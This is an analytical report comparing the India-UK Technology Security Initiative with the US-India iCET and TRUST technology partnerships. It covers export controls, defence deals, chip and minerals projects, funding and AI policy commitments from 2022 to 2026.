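# The India-UK Technology Security Initiative compared with the US-India iCET and TRUST

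## The US-India initiatives: iCET and its successor TRUST

India runs technology partnerships with the United States and the United Kingdom through national security advisers, whereas most governments would put a science or trade ministry in charge. The American partnership began in 2022 as the Initiative on Critical and Emerging Technology (iCET) and has been called TRUST ("Transforming the Relationship Utilizing Strategic Technology") since February 2025. The British partnership, the Technology Security Initiative (TSI), began in July 2024 and has a similar scope.

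A national security adviser advises a head of government on security and coordinates the relevant ministries. In Washington, the adviser works with the National Security Council staff in the White House. In New Delhi, Ajit Doval holds the post, supported by the National Security Council Secretariat. Neither office issues export licences or runs laboratories. Chaudhuri (2023), in *What is the United States-India Initiative on Critical and Emerging Technology (iCET)?*, describes their strength as the ability to convene the ministries that do those things and ask why something has not progressed.

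Governments officially use the term "critical and emerging technologies" for technologies they consider important to both security and economic growth. The term usually covers AI, semiconductors, quantum computing, biotechnology, advanced telecommunications and space. Most of these technologies are dual-use, meaning they have both civilian and military uses. An infrared sensor can go into a weather satellite or a missile, so a government that wants its companies to sell the sensor for civilian use also has to worry that it could end up in weapons.

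Governments act on that worry through export controls, which require a licence to send sensitive goods, software or know-how abroad. The two main sets of US controls are the State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover weapons and military technology, and the Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations, which cover commercial and dual-use goods. For decades, both made it hard for India to obtain American technology. India tested nuclear devices in 1974 and 1998, stayed outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty and bought much of its weaponry from Moscow. In the late 1990s, some 300 Indian companies were on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which imposes extra licence requirements on exports to named buyers.

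Much of that had already disappeared before iCET began. *The U.S.–India Initiative on Critical and Emerging Technology (iCET)*, an assessment for the think tank Carnegie India (Chaudhuri and Bhandari, 2024), reports that the number of Indian companies on the list was in single digits by 2024. In 2018 Washington had also given India a licence exception otherwise meant for close allies. Less than 0.5 per cent of US exports to India now need a Commerce Department licence, and the department refuses only about 1 per cent of applications from all countries.

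Those figures, which make the Indian complaint look exaggerated, exclude the applications that firms never make. An ITAR application can run to 800 pages, and a start-up cannot prepare one without a Washington law firm. Indian trade under the 2018 exception came to about $7.7 million in 2022, compared with $1.3 billion for other countries. The controls are also tightest on what India most wanted, such as jet engines, spacecraft components and thermal imaging. Senior Indian officials told Chaudhuri and Bhandari that exemptions and lighter rules were a major objective of iCET from the start.

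### iCET, 2022 to 2024

President Joe Biden and Prime Minister Narendra Modi announced iCET in Tokyo in May 2022. Doval and his American counterpart, Jake Sullivan, launched it in Washington on 31 January 2023. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2023) on the launch listed six fields: research and innovation, defence, semiconductors, space, scientific talent and next-generation telecommunications. The two sides planned a second meeting for later that year but held it on 17 June 2024. The White House's *Joint Fact Sheet* (2024) on that meeting listed eight fields, adding one for biotechnology and another for clean energy and critical minerals.

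Journalists kept asking what "the deal" was. Chaudhuri replied in 2023 that there was none, because iCET was a framework of eight to ten streams, each requiring its own bargains. That answer is fair, but it makes the initiative hard to judge, because the two governments could count almost anything that happened between them as a result. Chaudhuri and Bhandari accept that officials feel pressure to "pad" such texts, though they found no falsehoods in them. For example, the White House, in its *Fact Sheet* (2023) on Modi's state visit that June, welcomed a $650 million American battery-materials factory planned by the Indian firm Epsilon Carbon. In February 2025, President Trump welcomed an Epsilon battery-materials investment in North Carolina.

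Chaudhuri and Bhandari give the fullest account of what iCET achieved. They acknowledge that they took part in its meetings for two years, that they rely on unnamed officials, and that nobody can cleanly separate iCET's effect from that of two decades of earlier work. They conclude that iCET succeeded, but the evidence supports this conclusion much better for some results than for others.

The case for crediting iCET is strongest for the new channels it set up. In March 2023 the US commerce secretary and India's foreign minister announced a Strategic Trade Dialogue on export controls, which first met that June. American licensing officials ran a workshop for about fifty Indian companies and organisations in Bengaluru in April 2023, and over a hundred attended another set in December. Some Indian entrepreneurs then got licences in three to four months, when a year or more had been normal.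 INDUS-X, a network linking defence start-ups, investors and universities in the two countries, went from a small meeting in Delhi in April 2023 to a public launch in Washington two months later. The progress on both export controls and INDUS-X was modest. Washington ruled out a blanket ITAR waiver for India, while in 2024 it moved to exempt billions of dollars of defence trade with Australia and Britain. A planned INDUS-X investment fund still did not exist by October 2024.

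A second group consists of older projects that iCET helped advance. India had been pursuing American MQ-9B surveillance drones since at least 2016, and its defence ministry approved the need for them in June 2023. The sale then stalled in Washington while members of Congress questioned the administration about an alleged assassination plot on US soil, purportedly with official Indian involvement. The State Department formally notified Congress of the sale on 1 February 2024, and the governments signed for 31 drones on 15 October. Chaudhuri and Bhandari are convinced that the backing of the two security councils was critical. That is plausible, since few arms sales survive such a scandal without a senior defender, but a White House that wanted the sale could have defended it without iCET.

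The boldest claim about iCET's effect concerns space. A senior official told the two authors that without iCET, India would not have joined the Artemis Accords, the US-led principles for exploring the Moon, which it signed in June 2023 as the twenty-seventh member. The official had a clear interest in crediting iCET, but talks had been under way since 2022 and needed a high-level push to finish, which is part of an adviser's office's role. The authors were less sure what India gained in practice. iCET's texts also mention NISAR, a radar satellite, but the American and Indian space agencies had agreed to build it years earlier, and iCET only announced its progress.

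### Two promises followed through: the jet engine and the chip plant

The best-known promise concerned a jet engine. General Electric (GE) wanted to make its F414 fighter engine in India with the state-owned Hindustan Aeronautics Limited (HAL), for a new version of India's light combat aircraft. At the launch in January 2023, the White House said it had GE's application and promised a quick review. The companies signed a memorandum of understanding on 22 June 2023. The State Department notified Congress on 28 July, Congress did not object within thirty days, and by the end of August the American government had completed its part of the process. Seven months is fast for technology that Washington had long refused to share, and officials told Chaudhuri and Bhandari that the effort "broke a lot of eggs" inside the system.

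After that, the deal was left to the two companies, and progress slowed. In June 2024 the advisers noted "progress in negotiations". In September 2024 Biden and Modi, in the White House's *Joint Fact Sheet* (2024) on their last meeting, praised "ongoing collaboration" on jet engines in general. In February 2025 President Donald Trump and Modi did not mention the engine. iCET can therefore be credited with the American clearance, for a deal that predates it, but it could not influence the price and terms agreed between a private American firm and an Indian state company.

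Reports often confuse this deal with a separate order for 99 of GE's older F404 engines, as Chaudhuri and Bhandari do. HAL buys the F404 for the Tejas Mk1A, an earlier version of the aircraft. Even that simpler purchase has gone badly. Rana (2026) reported in *GE ships three more F404 engines to HAL* that GE shipped three more engines in the late summer of 2026, bringing the total to ten, and that HAL had still not delivered its first Mk1A, which was more than two years behind schedule.

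The American chipmaker Micron's project in India has a better record but a weaker link to iCET. In June 2023 Micron announced a $2.75 billion plant in Gujarat to assemble and test memory chips. It put up $825 million, or 30 per cent, and India's central government and the state of Gujarat provided the remaining $1.9 billion or so. Construction started in September 2023, and a year later Chaudhuri and Bhandari expected the plant to be ready by 2025. Indian officials extended their subsidies to assembly and testing, exempted the sector's imported inputs and equipment, and agreed in advance with Micron how India would tax it. The tax agreement took less than six months, while comparable cases take up to six years.

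The two authors say that Micron's investment in India was not a direct result of iCET, but they credit iCET with creating the mood that made the tax agreement possible. The subsidy alone explains a good deal of the investment. So does the Chinese internet regulator's declaration in May 2023 that Micron's chips posed serious security risks, though the announcement in India came only a month later, so the ruling probably confirmed a plan already in motion. The plant was announced under iCET, which may also have sped up the paperwork.

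The initiative's own funding was small by comparison. By September 2024 the two governments had chosen 11 joint research projects worth a little over $5 million and another 12 worth nearly $10 million, and INDUS-X had offered up to $1.2 million to ten companies. Together these came to about $16 million, less than a hundredth of the public subsidy for Micron's plant. The largest item, a Global Challenges Institute for university partnerships, was still only a plan in these texts. In June 2024 the advisers spoke of "unlocking" more than $90 million for it over five years; three months later the leaders planned to "mobilize up to" that sum. Biden and Modi also hailed a chip factory for military and telecoms uses in September 2024, with the US Space Force as a partner, but it had no published cost.

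### What TRUST kept, dropped and added

Trump and Modi announced TRUST in a joint statement in Washington on 13 February 2025. The full text is in narendramodi.in's *India - U.S. Joint Statement* (2025). TRUST's central element was a roadmap for AI infrastructure. The table compares the rest of the statement with the White House texts of 2023 and 2024.

| Subject | Under iCET, 2023–24 | Joint statement of February 2025 |
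|---|---|---|
| Semiconductors, quantum, biotechnology, space, defence | Present | Present |
| Critical minerals | Lithium and rare-earth projects abroad; joint research on processing | Kept, with a new programme to recover minerals from heavy industry |
| Pharmaceutical ingredients | A consortium with South Korea, Japan and the EU | A bilateral plan for more Indian manufacturing, including in the United States |
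| Start-ups | INDUS-X, for defence | INDUS-X kept; INDUS Innovation added for space, energy and other fields |
| Trusted vendors | Secure and trusted telecoms products | "Verified technology vendors" across all fields |
| Export controls | Renewed effort, including through the Strategic Trade Dialogue | Almost the same sentence, without the dialogue |
| Clean energy | Solar, wind, storage, hydrogen | Gone; oil, gas and nuclear power appear outside TRUST |
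| 5G and 6G networks | A heading of their own | Only a mention among research topics |
| Democratic values in technology | In the opening paragraphs | Only in the general preamble |

Many people read this as iCET under a new name. The Wire, an Indian news site, compared the two leaders' statements the same week and found that iCET no longer appeared, while TRUST had a "strikingly similar aim". The Indian government more or less agrees. The Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser's *US - India TRUST Initiative* page adds "formerly iCET" to the name and calls TRUST the "evolved form" of its predecessor. The same page wrongly presents critical minerals and biotechnology as new domains. The advisers had identified biotechnology and rare-earth processing for future work in January 2023, and both had headings by June 2024. Pharmaceutical ingredients were also an iCET subject. Trump's officials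 did change the arrangement, from a consortium of five partners to a bilateral push that would also bring Indian factories to America.

Chaudhuri (2025), in *What is the India–United States TRUST Initiative?*, argued for a different reading. In his account TRUST came with conditions that iCET never had. Negotiators told him that the joint statement hinged in large part on a trade agreement, and that the White House also wanted India to amend its nuclear liability law so that American companies could sell reactors there. These two matters would "ultimately shade all else". The motive had shifted as well. Under Biden, competition with China gave American officials a reason to work overtime for India. Under Trump, they took care to present TRUST as a bilateral affair, and Chaudhuri could not tell where India stood in the administration's wider strategy. (China had not quite disappeared. The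 leaders also promised to counter unfair export controls by third parties that exploit concentrated supply chains, and it is hard to think whom else they meant.)

Both readings are valid. TRUST covers the same subjects as iCET, except for clean energy and most of telecoms, but the terms are new because India now had to offer something in return, on trade and nuclear law, before it could count on the technology. Writing in April 2025, Chaudhuri thought this business-like approach might well deliver faster, a view that events over the rest of the year tested.

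### The downturn of 2025 and the recovery of 2026

In the joint statement, Trump and Modi promised the first part of the trade agreement by the autumn of 2025, the AI roadmap by the end of the year and another INDUS-X summit in between. The first delay came almost immediately, when the US national security adviser called off a trip to India planned for April. Officials had expected to launch TRUST formally during that visit.

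The trade talks then faltered, and in August 2025 Trump raised tariffs on many Indian goods to 50 per cent, half of that as a penalty for India's purchases of Russian oil. New Delhi also denied his claim to have brokered the ceasefire between India and Pakistan in May. Trump had planned to visit India late in the year for a summit of the Quad (the United States, India, Japan and Australia), but the summit did not take place.

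It is difficult to say how far the tariffs held up the technology work. Neither government cancelled TRUST, and the adviser's trip had fallen through months before the August tariffs, so the tariffs cannot explain all of the delay. They could still have slowed the work without either government saying so. If Chaudhuri's negotiators were right that trade would overshadow everything else, a trade dispute was bound to deprive TRUST of the high-level meetings at which officials settle technology issues. iCET had survived the assassination affair because the White House wanted the drone sale to go ahead, but in 2025 the White House itself was putting pressure on India.

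Outside AI, the recovery of 2026 has so far produced more declarations than projects. In February India joined Pax Silica, a US-led coalition on AI supply chains, and signed a statement on AI with the US. In November it signed the coalition's San Francisco Declaration, which covers subjects including critical minerals and chip design, according to Hindustan Times' *San Francisco Declaration* (2026). At a Washington roundtable in June, K. Nagaraj Naidu of India's foreign ministry said the two countries were "moving from principles to projects". *India-Us deepen AI, chip partnership* (2026), a report on the event by the news agency IANS, includes similar remarks from other Indian officials and from industry, but no new project, sum or date.

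Officials began discussing TRUST again in the autumn. In September, the US ambassador explained it in a social media post that covered undersea cables among other topics, according to *क्या है ट्रस्ट?* (2026) in the Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala. Hindustan Times' *Ahead of Marco Rubio's India visit* (2026) reported that a team from the US National Security Council was likely to visit New Delhi in October to "revive" technology ties, which suggests that those ties had weakened.

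Secretary of State Marco Rubio arrived in Mumbai on 20 October for his second visit in five months. In describing the first day's talks publicly, he mentioned energy security and defence cooperation, and he praised India's progress in diversifying its oil supply away from Russia. On the way, he had called the trade deal "very close", as The New Indian Express reported in *Energy, defence on table as Rubio meets Jaishankar amid US-India strains* (2026). Trump and Modi had promised the first part of the deal for the previous autumn.

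## The India-UK Technology Security Initiative

Britain and India signed a trade agreement in July 2025, while the United States and India were still negotiating theirs in October 2026. Tariff disputes have therefore not delayed the TSI. It has also attempted less than iCET did, and most of its results so far are research programmes, university partnerships and a data platform.

### Origins and legal status

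The TSI builds on the India-UK Roadmap 2030, a plan for closer relations that Boris Johnson's government agreed with India in 2021, but its more immediate model was the US-India iCET. Early in 2023, on his way home from launching iCET in Washington, Doval stopped in London to see his British counterpart, Sir Tim Barrow. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak broke with protocol and dropped in on the meeting, and the British side told the Indians it found iCET's structure attractive, according to *The India-United Kingdom Technology and Security Initiative* (Chaudhuri, Bharadwaj et al., 2025).

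David Lammy announced the TSI in New Delhi on 24 July 2024, on his first visit to India as foreign secretary. Labour had won the general election less than three weeks earlier, so officials had probably done most of the negotiating under the Conservatives. Keir Starmer's government ended in 2026, and the TSI continues under Prime Minister Burnham.

The UK Government's press release on the launch, *Foreign Secretary meets Indian Prime Minister Modi*, called the TSI a "first of its kind agreement". The text that the two governments published uses weaker language. The UK Government's *UK-India Technology Security Initiative factsheet* (2024) describes the TSI as "a platform and a strong signal of intent". The factsheet has no signatures, no budget and almost no deadlines, and the TSI appears to have no treaty or dedicated fund. Either government could drop it without breaking a legal obligation.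 Anything binding or funded has come through separate arrangements that carry the TSI's name, such as research grants and contracts between universities.

### The seven fields

The national security advisers coordinate the TSI, but ministries carry it out. In Britain, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) is responsible for six of the seven fields. India divides the fields among five ministries and departments. The table separates the factsheet's firmest promises, which use verbs such as "launch" and "set up", from steps the governments only undertook to explore or encourage.

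| Field | Responsible in India and Britain | Firmest promises | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telecoms | Department of Telecoms; DSIT | A joint research programme in 2024; a partnership between two testing centres | Joint work on 6G; pilot projects in each other's networks |
| Critical minerals | Ministry of Mines; Foreign Office and energy department | A supply chain observatory; a roadmap; innovation pilots | A recycling centre in India; new extraction methods |
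| Semiconductors | MeitY; DSIT | A wider mandate for an existing dialogue | Research on chip design and packaging; closer supply chains |
| AI | MeitY; DSIT | A channel for policy exchange; a conference on bias | Sharing knowledge on models and data |
| Quantum | Department of Science and Technology; DSIT | A high-level dialogue; support for joint hackathons | Research and industry projects |
| Biotechnology and health technology | Department of Biotechnology; DSIT | A partnership on engineering biology; another on women's health technology | The choice of projects within a long list of subjects |
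| Advanced materials | Department of Science and Technology; DSIT | A high-level dialogue; collaboration on graphene | Joint research ventures; qualification and certification |

The initiative's most definite plans were for telecoms and critical minerals. The telecoms plans focused on Open RAN, which lets an operator combine radio equipment from different suppliers instead of buying a whole system from one. Britain's SONIC Labs, which the telecoms regulator Ofcom runs with the innovation centre Digital Catapult, was to work with India's Centre for Development of Telematics on testing such equipment. On semiconductors, the governments promised only to "seek opportunities" for research, trade missions and training. They called quantum "an important area for discussion" and planned to start by learning about each other's national strategies.

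The factsheet also covers internet governance and technical standards, including wider use of domain names in non-Latin scripts. *Exploring New Frontiers*, an early assessment by Nachiappan and Tanwar from the National University of Singapore, describes this as one difference from iCET and the lack of a clear defence component as another. Britain and India do cooperate on defence, but outside the TSI. In October 2025 Starmer and Modi announced an initial supply of Lightweight Multirole Missiles to India and confirmed their plan for an agreement on electric propulsion for Indian naval vessels. Comparing the TSI alone with iCET's drones and jet engine would therefore understate what Britain and India do together.

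### Export licences and regulation

The initiative set up a separate mechanism for export controls, which had dominated India's dealings with Washington. India's Ministry of External Affairs and the British government were to lead it jointly, using it to promote trade in critical and emerging technologies and resolve "relevant licensing or regulatory issues". It is separate from the advisers' reviews and is the natural place to raise a stalled licence application.

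Members of techUK, the British technology trade association, complained that British export licences were harder to get than American or Japanese ones. A general authorisation, GEA001, lets British exporters send certain controlled goods to low-risk countries without applying each time, but it does not cover India. A separate open licence for India covers only a limited range of products. For the rest, exporters have to apply case by case to the Export Control Joint Unit, which aims to decide within 60 days. In *Securing the Future* (2025), techUK and the Confederation of Indian Industry asked the British government to widen the open licence or add India to GEA001.

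techUK added that American competitors face no delay at all, thanks to the licence exception that Washington gave India in 2018. This goes too far, since exporters made little use of that exception in 2022 and ITAR still applies to military technology. The British complaint is stronger where it concerns the narrow scope of Britain's own open licence, which the government could change by itself.

A company applying for an export licence can describe its product and the likely buyer, but a university research team often cannot, because the technology does not exist yet. British academics told Chaudhuri and colleagues that the controls made joint research with India "extremely onerous". The rules exempt work at the two earliest stages of development, though where those stages end is partly a matter of opinion. Applicants also have fewer precedents than in the United States, since Britain's export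 control legislation dates only from 2002.

In May 2025 Chaudhuri and colleagues proposed copying two features of iCET, the Strategic Trade Dialogue and the workshops for exporters. Two months later, the Indian and UK leaders' Vision 2035 called for regular "Strategic Export & Technology Cooperation Dialogues" on licensing and export controls, in sectors including defence, security and aerospace. Parpiani quotes the passage in a blog post for The Times of Israel. It gave the 2024 promise a name and a wider scope. But none of the results the governments listed in July 2025, October 2025 or April 2026 concerns licensing, so there is no public sign yet that exporting to India has become easier.

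### Results outside AI

The governments published their first list of results on 24 July 2025, the TSI's first anniversary. Lokmat Times' *India, UK mark one year of Tech Security Initiative* (2025) reports that the list included a £7 million joint research programme on future telecoms, the work between SONIC Labs and its Indian counterpart, and a partnership on women's health technology between Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Research and India's Department of Biotechnology. The two countries' research funders had already announced the telecoms money on the day the TSI was launched, as part of an older science partnership. The health partnership was at an early stage, since a British minister later described it as a letter of intent.

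On the same day in London, Modi and Starmer endorsed a ten-year plan. The UK Government's *India-UK Vision 2035* (2025) summarises its technology section as a focus on telecoms, AI and critical minerals, "laying the ground for future collaboration" on semiconductors, quantum, biotechnology and advanced materials. A year after launching all seven fields together, the leaders had in effect prioritised three of them. This was sensible, because the other four had produced little, apart from some activity in biotechnology.

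The largest sum followed when Starmer visited Mumbai on 8 and 9 October 2025. In the UK Government's *India-UK Joint Statement* (2025), he and Modi welcomed an India-UK Connectivity and Innovation Centre with at least £24 million of joint funding for its first phase. The money covers four years, or about £6 million a year from the two governments combined, according to the UK Government's *India-UK Connectivity and Innovation Centre* (2025). BT, Ericsson and Nokia planned to contribute to the research. The centre is to work on using AI to run networks, on telecoms cybersecurity, and on "non-terrestrial" networks, such as satellites that cover areas without masts.

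The leaders also welcomed a Critical Minerals Processing and Downstream Collaboration Guild, meant to build partnerships in the stages after mining. In biotechnology, they pointed to agreements between the British gene-sequencing company Oxford Nanopore and an Indian centre for DNA diagnostics, and between Britain's Centre for Process Innovation and Indian state research institutes. They gave no sums for the guild or these agreements.

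British ministers have sometimes answered questions about the TSI by citing results that do not quite answer them. In August 2025, an MP asked how far the TSI had unlocked investment in new technologies. In his reply, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Technology* (2025), the trade minister Chris Bryant gave the £7 million telecoms programme as an example, but that is public research money, not investment that the TSI attracted. He also cited jobs that Indian investment had created in Britain, without linking them to the TSI.

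The fullest account came in a House of Commons debate on 28 April 2026, recorded in Hansard's *UK-India Technology Security Initiative* (2026). Kanishka Narayan, a junior minister at DSIT, spoke of £1.3 billion in further investment after Starmer's trip and of Indian companies expanding in Britain, again without showing that the TSI had led to either. Outside AI, he credited the TSI with the connectivity centre, the health letter of intent, the minerals guild and the observatory. He also mentioned a February visit to Mumbai and Hyderabad by a delegation of small biotechnology and pharmaceutical firms. He reported nothing on semiconductors or quantum. Narayan said the British national security adviser had held talks in Delhi the week before, and that the two sides had agreed that the next phase must prioritise business engagement and growth.

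Yvette Cooper, by then foreign secretary, visited Delhi in June 2026. *EAM Jaishankar, UK Foreign Secy Cooper launch initiatives on critical minerals* (Jacob, 2026) lists three main results: the launch of the minerals observatory, approval for a University of Liverpool campus in Bengaluru, and an agreement on a maritime security centre. Of these, only the observatory is part of the TSI.

### The critical minerals observatory

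The minerals observatory is the clearest case of a 2024 promise that the partners carried out. In the factsheet, the two governments undertook to set up the observatory, led by the University of Cambridge and the Indian Institutes of Technology in Bombay and Dhanbad, to share data on how minerals move through supply chains. A manufacturer may know who sells it a battery but not where the cobalt came from or who refined it, and a government needs that information for a whole economy to predict shortages.

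In October, Jones (2024) reported in *UK-India partnership to develop mineral supply chain observatory* that Cambridge's Institute for Manufacturing, the Centre for Process Innovation and IIT Bombay would track lithium, copper, nickel and cobalt from mine to factory and collect data on risks, shortages and recycling opportunities. By July 2025 the observatory's first phase was complete, and the governments announced £1.8 million for a second, with more digital infrastructure and a satellite campus in Dhanbad, home of the old Indian School of Mines. Starmer and Modi announced the second phase again in Mumbai in October 2025.

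Cambridge signed a research collaboration agreement with the Dhanbad institute and its technology hub, TEXMiN, in March 2026, according to PSU Watch, an Indian news site citing a ministry statement. The contract is much firmer than anything in the factsheet. In the April debate, Narayan put the funding for the second phase at £1.5 million, and Hansard printed his correction to £1.8 million the next day.

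On 4 June, Cooper and India's mines minister, G. Kishan Reddy, launched the observatory, nearly a year after its first phase ended. The UK Government press release *Foreign Secretary completes landmark trip to China and India* describes it as an AI tool that provides real-time information on mineral flows and identifies weak points in supply chains. The release also states that India "will commit" £1.2 million to the Dhanbad campus.

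That £1.2 million is probably not additional money. Analytics Insight's *India UK Technology Security Initiative expands* carried an earlier announcement of the £1.8 million, which included £600,000 from a centre belonging to Gujarat Mineral Development Corporation, a state-owned mining company, leaving exactly £1.2 million. If this is the same £1.2 million, Cooper was announcing part of a sum that the governments had published eleven months before, and Indian institutions are paying for the entire second phase. Britain would then be contributing expertise from Cambridge but no new cash.

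The observatory now exists, with a working tool and a contract, so it has progressed further than most of the TSI's promises. Its usefulness is less clear, because officials have described what the tool can do but have not identified a purchase, investment or policy that it changed. It may also have a branch in Gujarat. In November 2026, Hindustan Times' *India’s first AI-powered Critical Mineral Observatory launched in Ahmedabad* (2026) reported on a launch at a roundtable with British and Japanese delegates, but the connection with the Cambridge project is unconfirmed.

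### Too broad and too thinly funded?

In May 2025, after a closed meeting with sixty officials, scientists and investors, Chaudhuri and colleagues made the main criticism of the TSI, which was that they could not find a clear strategic reason for it. Biden and Modi had both backed iCET, whereas civil servants seemed to be driving the British partnership, and it risked becoming "yet another science-and-technology bridge" of the kind that both countries already had with others. Nachiappan and Tanwar had suggested the year before that the reason was a shared wish to depend less on China. But that motive applies to almost every technology partnership India has with a Western government, and it does not help officials choose among the TSI's seven fields.

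Chaudhuri and colleagues wanted the governments to choose a few ambitious projects, such as developing a new kind of chip made from graphene and other materials only an atom or so thick. The Indian Institute of Science in Bengaluru has the clean rooms for it, and the University of Manchester has a graphene institute with funding of about $100 million. The factsheet had already named both institutions as partners. A year later, the governments promised to continue the collaboration, but it still had no joint project or budget.

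The funding is modest. The sums published outside AI are £7 million for telecoms research, £24 million for the connectivity centre and £1.8 million for the observatory, or just under £33 million if none of them overlap. India has allocated $8.8 billion to its semiconductor programme alone. techUK also objected that the £7 million went mainly to universities and other early-stage research, and less to companies that could turn research into products. Its members would gain from a change, but the objection is fair because both governments now say they want business growth.

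The TSI's founders designed it to reinforce existing work and broaden the mandates of existing bodies, while research councils and ministries continued to provide the money. The small size of its own budget is therefore weak evidence against it. iCET's own grants and prizes came to less than half of the TSI's total. The telecoms work best supports this defence, because in fifteen months officials went from a research call under an older programme to a four-year centre with industrial partners.

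It is less convincing for semiconductors, where there is plenty of public money to direct. Chaudhuri and colleagues urged India to connect its national semiconductor and minerals missions more clearly with the TSI, which suggests that the TSI was not yet steering them. In a Delhi interview on 3 December 2026, reported in Webindia123's *UK, India focusing on semiconductor, AI security partnerships, says UK AI Minister* (2026), Narayan said that the two countries were focusing on partnerships between British chip research and India's semiconductor mission, but he did not name a chip project or a sum.

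## What each partnership says and does about AI

Britain and India usually describe their work on AI in terms of safety and responsibility, while the United States and India have concentrated since 2025 on data centres, chips and growth. This contrast fits the main texts of 2024 and 2025 fairly well, but it does not fit iCET, and it fits Britain's later work with India less and less.

### iCET: standards and small grants

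When iCET launched in January 2023, the White House announced that US and Indian research agencies would expand their joint work, including on AI. The two governments would also coordinate on common standards and benchmarks for trustworthy AI, consistent with democratic values. The US administration promised to work with Congress to make it easier to export high-performance computing technology to India.

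Biden and Modi went further during Modi's state visit that June. They promised to collaborate on trustworthy and responsible AI, including generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code), and to counter discrimination and bias. They also announced $2 million in grants for AI and quantum projects. By September 2024 the programme had made 17 awards, an average of under $120,000 each. IBM had meanwhile agreed with the Indian government to run its watsonx AI platform on Airawat, an Indian state supercomputer.

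### TRUST and the AI infrastructure roadmap

Under TRUST, the emphasis moved from research to construction. In February 2025, Trump and Modi committed to preparing an AI roadmap with companies. The roadmap would identify obstacles to financing, building, powering and connecting large American-made AI systems in India, and set milestones. The Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser also lists regulatory approvals as an obstacle. The leaders also promised to cooperate on data centres and access to computing power and processors.

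The phrase "U.S.-origin" in their statement tied the plan to American suppliers. India would get computing power sooner, and American chipmakers and cloud companies would gain orders. India had a particular reason to want access in writing, because a month earlier the outgoing Biden administration had published a rule capping the number of advanced AI chips that most countries could import. The rule exempted eighteen close partners, including Britain, but not India. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025.

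Neither government appears to have published the roadmap. The Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser describes milestones as "expected by end 2025" and gives no date of publication. The two governments' joint statement on AI, signed in February 2026, mentions TRUST but not a roadmap, which would be odd if they had finished one by the end of 2025. This evidence is indirect, and officials may have agreed on a version without publishing it.

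American companies evidently did not need to wait for the roadmap before making large investments. In October 2025, with the tariff dispute unresolved, Google announced a $15 billion AI data-centre hub in the Indian city of Visakhapatnam. A roadmap might still help with power supply or permits.

### What India signed in 2026

On 20 February 2026, at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, India joined Pax Silica, a coalition whose scope ranges from critical minerals and energy to chip-making and data centres. The United States, Britain and five other countries founded it in December 2025, and it had 25 members by August 2026, according to *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), a timeline by the American technology think tank ITIF. The founding declaration is a framework for strengthening supply chains and coordinating economic security, so India's obligations depend largely on later agreements.

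The two governments signed the AI Opportunity Partnership at the same summit, as a bilateral addendum to the Pax Silica Declaration. India's electronics and IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, witnessed the declaration's signing, according to *MEA calls Pax Silica Declaration and India-US AI Opportunity Partnership a milestone* (2026) by News On AIR, the Indian state broadcaster. The report does not name the signatories.

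The AI Opportunity Partnership uses its firmest wording on regulation. In the text printed in Kerala Kaumudi's *Crucial joint announcement; India and the US emerging as key strategic partners* (2026), India and the US "pledge to adopt and mainstream regulatory regimes" that advance innovation and promote investment. They only "plan to deepen cooperation" on minerals, energy and chips, and "intend to work together" on data centres, processors and AI models.

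The pledge would be hard to break because the governments named no law that either must pass, repeal or avoid, and gave no test of what counts as pro-innovation. It also required little change from India, because the country had no general AI law and MeitY's guidelines of November 2025 had favoured relying on existing laws. The pledge could matter more if a future Indian government wanted stricter rules, since American companies would quote it against them.

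The two governments also said they wanted to move beyond "the paralysis of fear" and described failure to lead in AI as a significant risk to the free world. Their list of joint work on data centres, processors, models and applications follows the 2025 TRUST statement almost word for word. But Trump and Modi said in 2025 that cooperation would address the "protections and controls" needed to protect the technology, and the 2026 text has no equivalent.

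In June 2026, the State Department opened a similar statement for other countries to sign at a Pax Silica summit in Washington. India was among the 35 that signed, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India Among 35 Nations In US-Led Push For Trusted Ai Supply Chains* (2026). Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state who runs Pax Silica, said at the summit that governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction", according to Prokerala's *US launches Pax Silica AI partnership* (2026).

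The signed text is milder than Helberg's remarks. In the version published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, the signatories "support the adoption of policies and frameworks" that promote innovation, whereas India and the United States had pledged to adopt such regimes. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) overstates this by calling it a commitment to growth over strict regulation, since the statement does not mention strict regulation. The signatories also plan to explore jointly exporting their "AI stack", meaning the chips, networks, models and applications that make up a working system.

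Talks on the margins of that summit may have been more useful to India, whose officials worried that Washington might cut off advanced AI models after Indian public services had come to rely on them. Patel (2026), in *India Hopeful on Continued AI Access After US Assurance*, quotes S. Krishnan, the top civil servant at MeitY, as saying that the Americans had told him access would not be cut off once provided. "I think that was an assurance," he added. A written promise of continued access would be worth more to India than most of what it signed in 2026, but neither AI Opportunity statement contains one, and Krishnan's wording leaves room for doubt.

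On 15 November India also signed the San Francisco Declaration with the United States, Britain and seven other members of Pax Silica. According to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026), the ten governments agreed to identify and protect sensitive technology and critical infrastructure. The technology includes software, components and know-how that a hostile power could steal or buy, and the infrastructure includes ports, energy networks and communications systems. The declaration calls for stronger enforcement of national policies that protect both, and the governments proposed five working groups, including one on "pro-innovation policy frameworks".

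This lets India take part in the working groups but gives it little else for now. Makhana Mornings' *India’s new AI supply-chain declaration reaches beyond the chip* (2026) notes that the text allocates no investment to India, awards no manufacturing contract and grants no automatic access to controlled technology. In March the State Department had announced plans to put $250 million into the Pax Silica Fund. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish how much of that money Congress had approved or officials had spent.

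### The TSI's promises on responsible AI

In the TSI factsheet of July 2024, the UK and Indian governments promised to work towards "safe, responsible, human-centric and trustworthy AI" and to strengthen the "interoperability" of their AI governance frameworks. Interoperable rules can differ, but a company that has tested and documented a product for one country's regulator should be able to use the same evidence in the other. This aim is consistent with India's later pledge to Washington, since light regulation can be as interoperable as strict regulation. However, the governments did not name any rule, standard or procedure that they meant to align, and neither country had a general AI law.

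The clauses on bias were more practical. An AI system is biased if it treats some groups systematically worse than others, for example by underrating loan applicants from one region. Britain and India planned joint challenges to detect bias, a platform for developing and testing remedies, and a conference.

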